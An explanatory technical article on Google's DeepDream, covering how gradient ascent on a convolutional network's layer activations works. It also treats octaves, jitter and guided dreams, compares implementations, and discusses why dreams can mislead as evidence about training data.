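# DeepDream as a Tool for Revealing Learned Features and Dataset Bias in Convolutional Networks

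## Convolutional networks and the idea of optimizing an image

DeepDream alters a photograph so that a trained image-recognition network responds to it more strongly. The user picks one of the network's internal layers, and the program repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels that increase that layer's response. Patterns that at first drew only a weak response from the layer gradually become visible to a person. Some layers produce strokes and ornaments, while others produce eyes, animals and buildings. Alexander Mordvintsev, a software engineer at Google, wrote the first version in May 2015, and Google published the method the following month.

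Most people first encountered DeepDream as a source of strange pictures, but its makers also offered it as a way to check what a network has learned. Using it this way requires inferring a feature inside the network from the picture, then inferring something about the training photographs from that feature, and either inference can be wrong even when the other is right.

### Layers, channels and positions

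A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network passes this grid through a chain of layers, each of which turns one grid of numbers into another. The main operation is convolution. A filter, which is a small block of numbers called weights, slides across the grid, and at every position the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. For example, a filter three pixels wide with weights −1, 0 and 1 gives 190 over grey values of 10, 10 and 200, where a dark area meets a bright one, and 0 over a flat area of 10, 10 and 10. This filter is a crude detector of edges that go from dark to light.

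After the sum comes the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$a = \max(0, z)$$

The example filter gives −190 over the values 200, 10, 10, and the ReLU turns that into 0, so the detector does not respond to edges of the opposite kind. The ReLU's output, $a$, is the unit's activation for that image. Without a nonlinear step like the ReLU, stacking convolutions would be pointless, because a chain of weighted sums is itself a single weighted sum.

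Each layer has many filters, each of which is a learned pattern detector. The network applies each filter at every position of the image, producing a grid of activations called a channel. A layer, a channel and a position therefore identify each activation. Between some layers, max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less.

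Filters in later layers work on the channels of the previous layer rather than on pixels, so they respond to combinations of patterns over a wider region of the image. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) list the width of this region for a network with five convolutional layers and an input 227 pixels across: 11 pixels for a unit in the first layer, 51 in the second, 99 in the third, and 163 in the fifth. These widths are upper limits. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed an image from a small central patch of activations, the region that mattered was sometimes much smaller.

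This wider reach lets later layers detect more complex patterns. In *Inceptionism*, the Google post that introduced DeepDream, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) write that the first layer typically detects edges and corners, the middle layers detect components such as doors or leaves, and the last few detect entire buildings or trees. The network learns these detectors during training. Much of the evidence for this progression comes from optimized images, so using it to judge how informative such images are would be circular. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* reports a different check, Network Dissection, which compares each channel's activations with photographs in which people have marked objects, parts, textures and colours. This comparison also found colours and textures in the lower layers and parts and objects in the higher ones.

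### GoogLeNet and the ImageNet challenge set

The architecture behind the 2015 dreams was GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built for that year's ImageNet competition. It has 22 layers with weights and takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Most of it consists of "Inception modules", which run filters of several sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) and a pooling branch side by side on the same input and then stack the resulting channels. The module with the label 4c, for instance, joins 128, 256, 64 and 64 channels into 512. Positions become fewer along the way, while channels on the whole become more numerous:

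| Stage of GoogLeNet | Positions | Channels | Activations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| Second convolution stage | 56 × 56 | 192 | 602,112 |
| Inception 3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 376,320 |
| Inception 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| Inception 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Class scores | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At the end, the network averages each of the 1,024 channels over its 49 positions, computes 1,000 class scores from the averages, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. GoogLeNet won the competition with a top-5 error of 6.67%, meaning the correct label was missing from its five best guesses for about one image in fifteen. The team got that figure by averaging the predictions of seven models over 144 crops of each image. A single model using one crop had a top-5 error of 10.07%, which is more relevant here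 because DeepDream uses a single network.

During training, Szegedy and colleagues attached two small extra classifiers partway up the network, at modules 4a and 4d, and added their errors to the total with a weight of 0.3. They did this to encourage the lower stages to learn features that already tell the classes apart, and removed both classifiers afterwards. Dreams made from the middle layers of such a network therefore use channels that were trained fairly directly to separate the 1,000 labels.

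Those labels come from the ImageNet challenge set. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 1,281,167 training images in the version used since 2012, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. The classes are nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and include a disproportionate number of dog breeds. The organizers entered each noun and its synonyms into several image search engines, in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each image contained the object. A check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels.

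The labels are accurate but give little detail. Each image has exactly one, whatever else it shows. In the average class, a single instance of the labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture, and the label does not indicate which part of the picture that is.

### Changing the weights and changing the pixels

Training starts from filters with arbitrary weights. The network processes a labelled image, and a loss function $L$ measures how far its output is from the correct label. An algorithm known as backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and computes the gradient, that is, how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

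$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ denotes all the weights and $\eta$ the step size. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through more than a million photographs, while the images stay fixed.

Visualization by optimization turns this round. The weights are now frozen at the values that training gave them, and backpropagation goes one step further, down to the pixels. If $x$ is the image and $a$ the activation of interest, each step is

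$$x \leftarrow x + \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

with a plus sign, since the aim is to raise the activation; hence "gradient ascent". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, state the contrast in just these terms, and also spell out what happens on the way down. A convolution passes the gradient back through a flipped copy of its filter. Max-pooling passes it only to the position that held the largest value, and a ReLU passes it only where its input was positive.

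The procedure needs only the network's weights. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) count this among its advantages in their survey of the field, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, because a network's training set is often unavailable. Inferring the training data from a picture is tempting for the same reason, since the picture may be the only evidence about that data that an outsider can get.

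### Activation maximization

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name, activation maximization: changing an input by gradient ascent so that a chosen part of the network responds more strongly. They wrote the problem as

$$x^* = \underset{\|x\|=\rho}{\arg\max}\; h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$ and $\rho$ fixes the overall size of the input. Without some limit of this sort one could often raise the activation just by turning up the contrast. In the first layer, where the quantity they maximized is a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the answer is a copy of the unit's own filter, up to scale. The method earns its keep in the layers above, where nobody can read a unit's preferred pattern off its weights.

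Their experiments were small, using two kinds of non-convolutional network with 28×28 images of handwritten digits and 12×12 patches of natural scenes. Starting from random pixels, they stepped along the gradient, rescaled the input after each step, and stopped when the activation had nearly stopped rising. Nine different random starts mostly led to the same pattern, which surprised them because the mathematics doesn't guarantee a single peak. They also fed each unit's finished pattern back into the network and found that it mainly activated that unit. The experiments could not show how far either result carries over to a network the size of GoogLeNet.

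Why synthesize an image at all, when one could search a large collection for the photographs that excite a unit most? Erhan and colleagues considered this, and so did Nguyen and colleagues, who give an example of the trouble with it. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone does not reveal whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Gradient ascent changes only what affects the activation. (Neuroscientists face the same choice of stimuli. Nguyen and colleagues compare the method with the work of Hubel and Wiesel, who in the 1950s showed a cat one image after another while they recorded from a cell in its visual cortex.)

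Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They maximized a class score, with a penalty on large pixel values:

$$\underset{I}{\arg\max}\; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

$S_c$ is the score for class $c$ before the softmax. The optimization uses this score rather than the softmax probability because a class's probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall, so an image can "maximize" one class merely by looking unlike the rest. The resulting images were recognizable but ghostly, with several aspects of an object scattered over each one. Without any constraint, the same procedure tends to produce fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but is unrecognizable to a person.

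### Two meanings of "inversion"

Some writers call the activation maximization of one channel "single-channel inversion". In most of the literature, however, inversion is a different task, namely reconstructing an image from the activations it produced. Mahendran and Vedaldi, who trace the idea to papers of the 1980s, take a photograph $x_0$, record its activations $\Phi_0$ at some layer, and look for an image with nearly the same ones:

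$$x^* = \underset{x}{\arg\min}\; \|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

The term $R$ favours images that look natural. Starting from noise, the optimization recovered a faithful but increasingly fuzzy version of the photograph from each successive convolutional layer. From the deepest layers, it produced rearranged parts of the photograph, such as several flamingos at different places and sizes where the original had one. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network to do the reconstruction, and recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities.

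Inversion in this sense measures how much of a particular photograph a layer retains. Activation maximization has no target photograph and shows what a unit responds to, whether or not any such image exists. DeepDream is easy to confuse with inversion because it also begins with a photograph, but it moves away from that photograph, and its objective has no term that keeps the result close to the original.

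### The Google post of June 2015

In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that there was "no clear understanding" of why these networks performed so well. Mordvintsev and colleagues began from the same complaint two years later. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), from the same month, addressed the same problem with open-source tools that optimize images for the features of every layer.

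Engineers train a network on examples and hope that it learns what matters (a fork needs a handle and two to four tines) and ignores what doesn't (its colour, size and orientation). The post by Mordvintsev and colleagues proposed checking this by generating an image that shows how the network represents a fork. Their first technique, activation maximization for a class, starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to increase the network's activation for a class such as "banana", while requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in natural images. For dumbbells, the resulting images exposed a fault in what the network had learned.

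In the second technique, which became DeepDream, the researcher supplies a photograph and picks a layer without specifying what to enhance. The program then strengthens whatever that layer has detected in the photograph. The post summarizes the instruction as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" If part of a cloud slightly excites the layer's bird detectors, the program makes it more like a bird, the detectors respond more strongly on the next pass, and eventually a detailed bird appears in the sky. The post describes this as letting the network decide, meaning only that the activations produced by the photograph determine how the image changes. The result therefore depends partly on the photograph. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees became buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves.

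In *DeepDream*, the historian of science Arthur I. Miller recounts how Mordvintsev woke just after midnight on May 18, 2015, wrote the DeepDream code, and put some of the images on an internal Google site, where they spread through the company before he got back to sleep. Two Oxford groups, Simonyan and colleagues and Mahendran and Vedaldi, had already kept a network's weights fixed and changed the image, so Miller can't be quite right to credit Mordvintsev with that idea and contrast it with the earlier Oxford work. Mordvintsev's method was new in combining a photograph as the starting point with a whole layer as the target.

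Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that the second technique gives "a qualitative sense of the level of abstraction" a layer has reached. They claimed more for the post's techniques as a whole, saying that these help people understand how networks classify images, improve network design, and check what a network has learned in training. They supported these claims with pictures but no measurements. The post contains no formula for "whatever it detected", but the code Google released in July contains one.

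## The DeepDream algorithm step by step

The formula takes up one line of *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the notebook of code and commentary that Google released on July 1, 2015. In the announcement, Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that readers could supply an image and choose the layer, the number of iterations and how far to zoom in. The notebook runs on Caffe, a neural-network library from Berkeley, and loads a pretrained GoogLeNet. The code is in Python 2, and Google made the repository read-only in December 2023, so anyone who wants to run it now has to port it or use one of the later versions, which do not all maximize the same quantity.

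### The objective and its gradient

The notebook's commentary describes the method as gradient ascent on the L2 norm of a layer's activations, that is, the square root of the sum of their squares. It is easier to work with half the sum of squares. If $a(x)$ is the list of all the layer's activations for an image $x$, over every channel and position, the objective is

$$L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|a(x)\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k a_k(x)^2$$

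Up to the factor of ½, this is what *Feature Visualization* (2017), a later guide to the field, lists as the DeepDream objective. To climb it, the program needs to know how $L$ changes with each pixel value $x_i$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k a_k\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial x_i}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla L = J^{\top} a$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is a table with one row for each activation and one column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that activation changes with that pixel value.

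Suppose a layer had only two activations, A at 3 and B at 1, and brightening a certain pixel by one level would raise A by 0.2 and lower B by 0.5. The gradient for this pixel is 3 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.1. This is positive, so the program brightens the pixel. B would lose more than A gains, but the change in A counts three times as much because A is three times as strong.

Computing the full Jacobian is impractical for a real photograph. For an image of 1024 by 575 pixels and the notebook's default layer, $J$ would have about 1.2 million rows and 1.8 million columns, or about two trillion entries. Backpropagation computes $J^{\top}a$ without building $J$, provided that it starts with $a$ as the gradient at the chosen layer.

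Caffe's *Blobs, Layers, and Nets*, part of the library's documentation, explains where those numbers go. For each layer's output Caffe keeps two arrays of the same shape. One, `data`, holds the activations, and the other, `diff`, holds the gradient of the objective with respect to those activations. Backpropagation fills in the `diff` arrays from the top down, and in training the loss function supplies the first one. DeepDream has no loss function, so the notebook fills in the `diff` of the chosen layer itself. The derivative of $\tfrac{1}{2}a_k^2$ with respect to $a_k$ is just $a_k$, which means that the correct gradient to start from is the activations themselves. Hence the one line:

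`dst.diff[:] = dst.data`

Training doesn't need the gradient with respect to the pixels, so Caffe normally doesn't compute it, and the notebook has to enable this with a setting called `force_backward`. The forward pass stops at the chosen layer and the backward pass begins there, so the layers above it never run. A dream made from a middle layer therefore involves no class scores, and a dog's face in it does not mean that the network classified anything as a dog.

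### One step of gradient ascent

Before the first step, the program puts the image's colour channels in the order blue, green, red, the order this network takes as input, and subtracts the average ImageNet colour (104, 116 and 122 on a scale from 0 to 255). Each step then goes as follows.

1. Draw two whole numbers at random between −32 and 32, and shift the image by that many pixels horizontally and vertically. Pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite one.
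2. Run the network forward up to the chosen layer.
3. Copy the layer's activations into its gradient array.
4. Run the backward pass down to the pixels, which gives $g = J^{\top}a$.
5. Add a multiple of $g$ to the image, with a step size of 1.5:

$$x \leftarrow x + 1.5\,\frac{g}{\operatorname{mean}|g|}$$

6. Shift the image back.
7. Clip every colour value to the range that a screen can display, 0 to 255 once the average colour is back in.

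The random shift is called jitter. GoogLeNet downsamples the image as it processes it, so neighbouring positions in the default layer lie 16 pixels apart on the image. Without the shift, those positions would fall on the same pixels at every step, and any unevenness that the grid causes in the gradient would build up there. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) adopted jitter within months for much the same reason, explaining that it counteracts the heavy downsampling in the early layers and makes the images crisper. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) credits the idea to the Google team and also finds that it makes images crisper, but notes that it fixes neither the unnatural colours nor the repeated fragments that fail to join into a whole. Both works cut a random window out of a larger canvas, whereas the notebook wraps the image round.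 Wrapping joins two unrelated edges in a seam, which moves from step to step but stays within 32 pixels of the border.

Dividing by the mean absolute gradient fixes the average size of the step. If three pixel values have gradients of 0.002, −0.001 and 0.003, the mean absolute gradient is 0.002, so the program multiplies each gradient by 1.5/0.002 = 750 and changes the pixel values by 1.5, −0.75 and 2.25 levels. The average size of these changes is 1.5 levels out of 255, and it would be the same if all three gradients were a thousand times smaller. One step size therefore works for any layer. Maximizing the norm, its square or half its square also gives the same step, since their gradients differ only in length.

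This has a consequence for anyone who reads dreams as evidence. A layer that barely reacts to a photograph gets steps of the same average size as a layer that reacts strongly, so how vivid a dream looks is a poor guide to how strongly the layer responded to the original. (If the layer does not respond at all, the gradient is zero everywhere and the notebook divides zero by zero. Later versions add a tiny constant to prevent this.)

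By default, the notebook takes ten steps at each image size. Ten steps can move the colour values by at most about 15 levels on average, but a pixel whose gradient is ten times the mean moves 15 levels in a single step. Clipping keeps such pixels within the valid colour range. If a user turns clipping off, the notebook rescales the contrast for display.

### Octaves

A network's filters have a fixed size in pixels, so running the procedure at a single image size would fill a photograph with motifs of roughly one size. TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial lists this as a fault of its own single-size version, along with noise and low resolution. The notebook therefore runs gradient ascent on a small copy of the photograph first, then on larger and larger ones. It calls these sizes octaves, though each is 1.4 times the last, whereas a musical octave doubles the frequency.

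With the default of four octaves, a photograph of 1024 by 576 pixels goes through these sizes (the notebook's own example, a picture of clouds, is one row of pixels shorter):

| Octave | Image size | Final width of a motif drawn 100 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 373 × 210 | 274 pixels |
| 2 | 522 × 294 | 196 pixels |
| 3 | 731 × 411 | 140 pixels |
| 4 | 1024 × 576 | 100 pixels |

The same detector can therefore produce a large face in the sky during the first octave and several smaller ones around it during the last.

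Simply enlarging the altered picture after each octave would blur the photograph. The notebook instead keeps the photograph and the changes apart. It prepares all four sizes of the photograph in advance, and carries from one octave to the next only the detail, meaning the difference between the altered picture and the photograph at that size:

```
detail = 0
for photo in copies, smallest first:
    x = photo + enlarge(detail)
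    ten times: x = step(x)
    detail = x - photo
output x
```

Suppose a pixel in the smallest copy starts at 120 and ends its ten steps at 150, so the detail there is +30. If the corresponding pixel in the next larger copy of the photograph is 118, it starts the second octave at about 148. The second copy keeps its fine grain, with the changes from the first added to it. Because the detail is always the difference from the untouched photograph, it accumulates, and the final image contains the changes from all 40 steps.

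The half-formed face from one octave is part of the input to the next, so the layer responds to it as it would to anything else in the photograph, but less strongly than before the enlargement. *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016), a version for the Keras library, prints the value of the objective as it runs. On a small copy of a photograph of the sky, the value rises from 0.45 to 5.69 over twenty readings. After the enlargement it falls to 1.11, then climbs to 8.30. At the last size it starts at 1.27 and reaches 9.10. The value presumably falls because the enlarged patterns no longer fit the filters well and the enlargement has smoothed them. The later octaves must therefore raise the objective again from a low value, but they start with an image that the earlier octaves have already pushed towards certain motifs.

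### Choosing a layer, and zooming

The notebook's default layer is `inception_4c/output`, the output of GoogLeNet's module 4c, which produces complex forms in the cloud photograph. In the same photograph, `inception_3b/5x5_reduce`, a small set of channels inside a lower module, enhances edges and textures, an effect described in the notebook as impressionist. The June post by Mordvintsev and colleagues shows the same progression, from strokes in the lower layers to whole objects in the higher ones. The notebook uses the term "layer" loosely, since the program accepts the name of any stored array in the network, including one branch of a module, as in the second example. Users can also combine several layers or select some of the activations.

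Users can also change the network. The notebook loads a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, but it states that many of the visuals in the June post came from a different network, trained on the MIT Places dataset of scenes. A picture from 2015 therefore cannot be used as evidence about ImageNet until we know which network produced it.

DeepDream can also run on its own output. In the notebook's zoom loop, the program runs the whole procedure, cuts 2.5% off each side of the result, enlarges what remains to full size and starts again, repeating this a hundred times. Each frame gets 40 steps, for a total of 4,000. The original photograph disappears quickly. The thirtieth frame, which the notebook displays, covers an area that was about 231 pixels wide in the 1024-pixel photograph. By the hundredth frame, that area is about six pixels wide, and everything visible has come from gradient ascent.

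According to the commentary, the original image becomes irrelevant after some iterations, so random noise would work just as well as a starting point. Some patterns also appear more often than others, which the commentary calls "suggestive of basins of attraction". A basin of attraction is a set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. If that is right, a long zoom reveals more about the network, and less about the photograph, than a single pass does. But the zoom's result still depends on the layer, the octaves and the step size, so Mordvintsev and colleagues go slightly too far in claiming that a dream from noise is purely the network's product.

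### Guided dreams

Because the basic method favours some patterns over others, Google soon added a way to steer it. *Guided Deep Dreams*, a blog post of July 28, 2015, describes the addition as recent. The user supplies a second image, called the guide. The program runs the guide through the network once and stores its activations at the chosen layer. The default is the output of module 3b, a lower layer than the default for ordinary dreams.

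At any one position of a layer, the activations of all the channels form a list of numbers, or vector, that describes what the layer detects there. Write $a_p$ for the vector at position $p$ of the dream and $g_q$ for the vector at position $q$ of the guide. The program computes the dot product of every $a_p$ with every $g_q$ and, for each $p$, keeps the $q$ with the largest result. In effect it maximizes

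$$L_{\text{guide}}(x) = \sum_p \max_q\; a_p(x)\cdot g_q$$

As before, the code only has to supply the gradient at the layer, which at position $p$ is now the best-matching guide vector, $g_q$, instead of the $a_p$ used in an ordinary dream. For example, suppose the layer has two channels, the dream's activations at one position are (2, 1), and the guide has two positions with activations (0, 5) and (3, 0). The dot products are 5 and 6, so the program passes back (3, 0). This gradient strengthens only the first channel, whereas the ordinary method would also have strengthened the second, because it was active. The program repeats the matching at every step, as the dream changes.

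McCaig, DiPaola and Gabora (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity*, applied DeepDream with guide images to a snapshot of a team member. With a photograph of a butterfly as the guide, a lower layer produced grid-like patterns in black, orange and yellow, and a higher layer produced shapes like wings and antennae, which do not appear in that form in either photograph. With a fire engine as the guide, the lower layer added rectangles and a reddish tinge to the face, and the higher layer added parts of trucks. When they used the snapshot as the guide for the fire engine image instead, the engine's windows turned into something like eyes.

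The guide therefore selects among features that the network already has, rather than being pasted into the picture, and it does so unevenly. McCaig and colleagues observe that DeepDream often focuses on one component of the guide, whereas neural style transfer, a related technique, draws on all of it. This is probably because a dot product grows with the magnitude of both vectors, so the guide positions with the largest activations tend to be chosen as matches everywhere in the image. According to the notebook, a high-resolution guide may also need shrinking, because the network learned its features from images of 224 by 224 pixels. The blogger behind *Guided Deep Dreams* settled on shrinking the guide's longer side to 224 pixels.

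### The Keras and TensorFlow versions

Most DeepDream implementations in tutorials are rewritten versions of the original notebook, and these versions differ in more than the library they use. *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* is the closest to the original, and a GitHub user called izgzhen posted a copy of it in 2018.

| | *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* | *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* | fchollet (Keras) | TensorFlow's tutorial |
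|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet | Inception V3 | Inception V3 |
| Layers | 4c | 4c | four, with weights from 1 to 2.5 | two |
| Objective | half the sum of squares | mean of squares | weighted mean of squares | mean of activations |
| Program divides gradient by | mean absolute value | mean absolute value | mean absolute value | standard deviation |
| Octaves and ratio | 4, 1.4 | 4, 1.4 | 3, 1.4 | 5, 1.3 |
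| Steps per octave | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Random shift | up to 32 pixels | up to 511 pixels | none | up to 512 pixels |

Some of these differences are only apparent. A mean of squares is a sum of squares divided by the number of activations, and normalizing the step cancels any such constant, so the first two columns describe the same objective. With several layers, the constants no longer cancel, because they affect how much each layer counts relative to the others, so fchollet divides each layer's sum by the layer's size before applying the weights. His sum leaves out two positions along each border to avoid artifacts. The two TensorFlow programs process big images in tiles of 512 pixels to save memory, and their large random shifts also keep the edges of the tiles from showing.

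Nor do the different treatments of the photograph's fine detail matter much in most of these versions. Let $p_n$ be the photograph at octave $n$, $x_n$ the altered picture at the end of that octave, and $U$ the operation of enlarging. Since $U$ is linear,

$$p_{n+1} + U(x_n - p_n) = U(x_n) + \bigl(p_{n+1} - U(p_n)\bigr)$$

The Caffe notebook computes the left side. *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* computes the right side, which enlarges the altered image and restores the fine detail that the photograph loses when it is shrunk and enlarged again. fchollet restores this detail only after the steps of that octave, so the ascent works on a blurrier image. TensorFlow's tutorial shrinks the photograph to 59% of its size, enlarges it in stages to 169%, and then returns it to its original size without restoring the detail lost in the first shrinking.

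The tutorial's objective differs from the 2015 notebook's. It averages the activations without squaring them, so every activation has the same weight, whereas squaring gives stronger activations more weight. The gradient is therefore proportional to $J^{\top}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, instead of $J^{\top}a$. For the pixel in the earlier example, which raised A by 0.2 and lowered B by 0.5, the sum is now 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the tutorial's method would darken the pixel that the 2015 notebook would brighten. The two objectives can therefore favour different motifs even with the same network, layer and photograph, and a motif that recurs under one may not recur under the other.

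*DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* notes that its images may differ from Caffe's even with the same objective, because its GoogLeNet was trained separately. The program also visualizes single channels, using the values before the ReLU because a feature that starts below zero would otherwise have no gradient. Its DeepDream mode uses the values after the ReLU, as the Caffe notebook does.

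## Why gradient ascent amplifies what the network already detects

The gradient of an ordinary dream is $J^{\top}a$, so each feature pushes on the pixels in proportion to its current activation. The push raises the activation, which makes the next push stronger. In the example from Mordvintsev and colleagues, a bird detector responds faintly to a cloud, and repeated steps strengthen that response until a bird appears in the sky.

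How fast the loop runs depends on the network. For a small step of size $\varepsilon$, the layer's new activations are

$$a(x + \varepsilon J^{\top}a) \;\approx\; a + \varepsilon JJ^{\top}a \;=\; (I + \varepsilon JJ^{\top})\,a$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. Each step therefore multiplies the old activations by a table of numbers. The entry of $JJ^{\top}$ in row $k$ and column $l$ is the amount by which activation $k$ rises when the program changes the pixels in favour of activation $l$. The diagonal entries are the squares of the features' gains. A feature's gain is how much its activation rises per unit of change in the image along the direction that excites it.

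If a feature with gain $g$ does not overlap with any other, each step multiplies its activation by $1 + \varepsilon g^2$, so the activation grows exponentially with the number of steps. The gain is squared because the backward pass multiplies the change in the pixels by $g$, and the next forward pass multiplies the effect of that change by $g$ again.

### A model with two features

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the loop. Suppose a layer has two features, A and B, whose patterns share no pixels. A detects bark and has a gain of 1, while B detects dogs' faces and has a gain of 2. In a photograph of a forest, A has an activation of 3 and B has an activation of 1. The step size is 0.1.

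The first step changes the image by 0.3 units (0.1 × 1 × 3) in the direction of A's pattern and by 0.2 units (0.1 × 2 × 1) in the direction of B's. A rises by 0.3, to 3.3. B rises by twice the change in its pattern, or 0.4, to 1.4. Every step multiplies A by 1.1 and B by 1.4.

| Steps taken | Activation of A | Activation of B | B's share of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
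| 1 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 15% |
| 4 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 43% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 55% |
| 10 | 7.8 | 28.9 | 93% |
| 20 | 20.2 | 836.7 | 99.9% |

Because the photograph activates A more strongly than B, the first two steps add more of A's pattern to the image. In later steps the network's gains matter more, and B, which has the higher gain, overtakes A at step 5. By step 20, B accounts for nearly the whole objective, even though A has grown almost sevenfold. A larger head start for A would only delay this. If the photograph had activated A at 30 instead of 3, B would have overtaken it at step 15.

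A short run mainly shows what a layer detects in a particular photograph, while a long run mainly shows which of the layer's features have high gains. Viewers can't tell from the number of steps alone which of these a dream shows, because the changeover depends on gains they usually don't know.

### Power iteration

The same process occurs in power iteration, a standard numerical method that repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and rescales the result to keep it from growing without limit. The vector turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most, unless it starts with no component in that direction. Here, the vector is a change to an image and the matrix is $J^{\top}J$, because a forward pass through the linearized network applies $J$ and a backward pass applies $J^{\top}$.

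In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) relate gradient ascent to power iteration. They study adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause a network to misclassify them, and look for the small change that the network magnifies most. One way to find it is gradient ascent, with the change rescaled to a fixed length after every step. They prove that this procedure becomes power iteration as the step size goes to infinity, because the gradient then outweighs the previous change to which it is added.

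DeepDream takes small steps that keep most of the previous image, so it approaches the direction of largest gain more slowly than pure power iteration would. In the two-feature model, each round of pure power iteration would multiply A by 1 and B by 4 before rescaling, and B would be ahead after one round.

Real networks appear to have directions of high gain that are shared across photographs. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) ran a form of power iteration on hidden layers of three image networks, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet50. They stacked the Jacobians of 64 photographs and computed the single pattern of pixel changes that most disturbed the chosen layer across all of them. They limited the pattern to 10 levels out of 255 at any pixel and added it to 50,000 other ImageNet photographs. The best pattern for VGG-19 changed the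 predicted class of about 60% of them, and a pattern computed from only 16 photographs changed 56%.

So one pattern carried over to tens of thousands of photographs that weren't used to compute it. Several of the patterns also looked much like published visualizations of an edge-detecting layer in GoogLeNet, which Khrulkov and Oseledets link to the similarity of the two methods. This is indirect evidence that high gain is largely a property of the network. They counted changed class labels instead of measuring the layer's response to each new photograph, and they altered the photographs far less than a finished dream does. The patterns resembled edges, and the experiment doesn't show that the high-gain pattern of a middle layer is a dog's face.

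### Sums, squares and fixed targets

The growth compounds because the program squares the activations. If it maximized their plain sum instead, as TensorFlow's tutorial does up to a constant factor, each step of the two-feature model would add 0.1 to A and 0.4 to B, whatever their current values. B would overtake A at step 7, and after 20 steps A would be 5 and B would be 9. The feature with the higher gain would still end up stronger, but A would be more than half as strong as B, compared with about a fortieth as strong when the activations are squared.

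Roth and colleagues give formulas for the general case, where the network's response is measured with an exponent $q$. Up to an overall scale, the backward pass then begins with each response raised to the power $q-1$. The plain sum corresponds to $q=1$ and DeepDream's objective to $q=2$. As $q$ grows, the strongest response increasingly outweighs the others. Khrulkov and Oseledets mostly used $q=10$, so their patterns depend more on the largest responses than DeepDream images do.

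Another option is to fix the weights in advance. Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning*, describe deep dreaming as gradient ascent on the dot product of the network's output with a fixed target, such as a list that selects the class "cat". They note that the starting point of the backward pass then doesn't depend on the network's current output. This is correct for their procedure, activation maximization of a class starting from a photograph, but that procedure lacks the feedback loop of the 2015 notebook, where the activations themselves replace the fixed target and change at every step.

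Optimizing a photograph for a fixed target can produce a pattern that the network did not detect in the original. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), which introduces a later method for optimizing a photograph towards one chosen feature, demonstrates this with a photograph of an iguana. Raising the class scores that the iguana inhibited most gave the image features of a school bus. A viewer could easily but wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. They could also miss a feature that the network did detect, because an image that already shows a feature as strongly as it can will not change when optimized for it.

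### Caricaturization

Between a target chosen in advance and one that changes at every step lies a target taken from the photograph and then frozen. Mahendran and Vedaldi proposed this method in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* under the name "caricaturization", and they credit the Google post as their inspiration. They record the layer's positive activations for the photograph $x_0$ and use them as fixed weights:

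$$\max_x\; \frac{\langle \Phi(x), \Phi_0\rangle}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}, \qquad \Phi_0 = \max\{0,\, \Phi(x_0)\}$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. The optimization starts from $x_0$, and other terms in the objective keep the colours within bounds and the image smooth.

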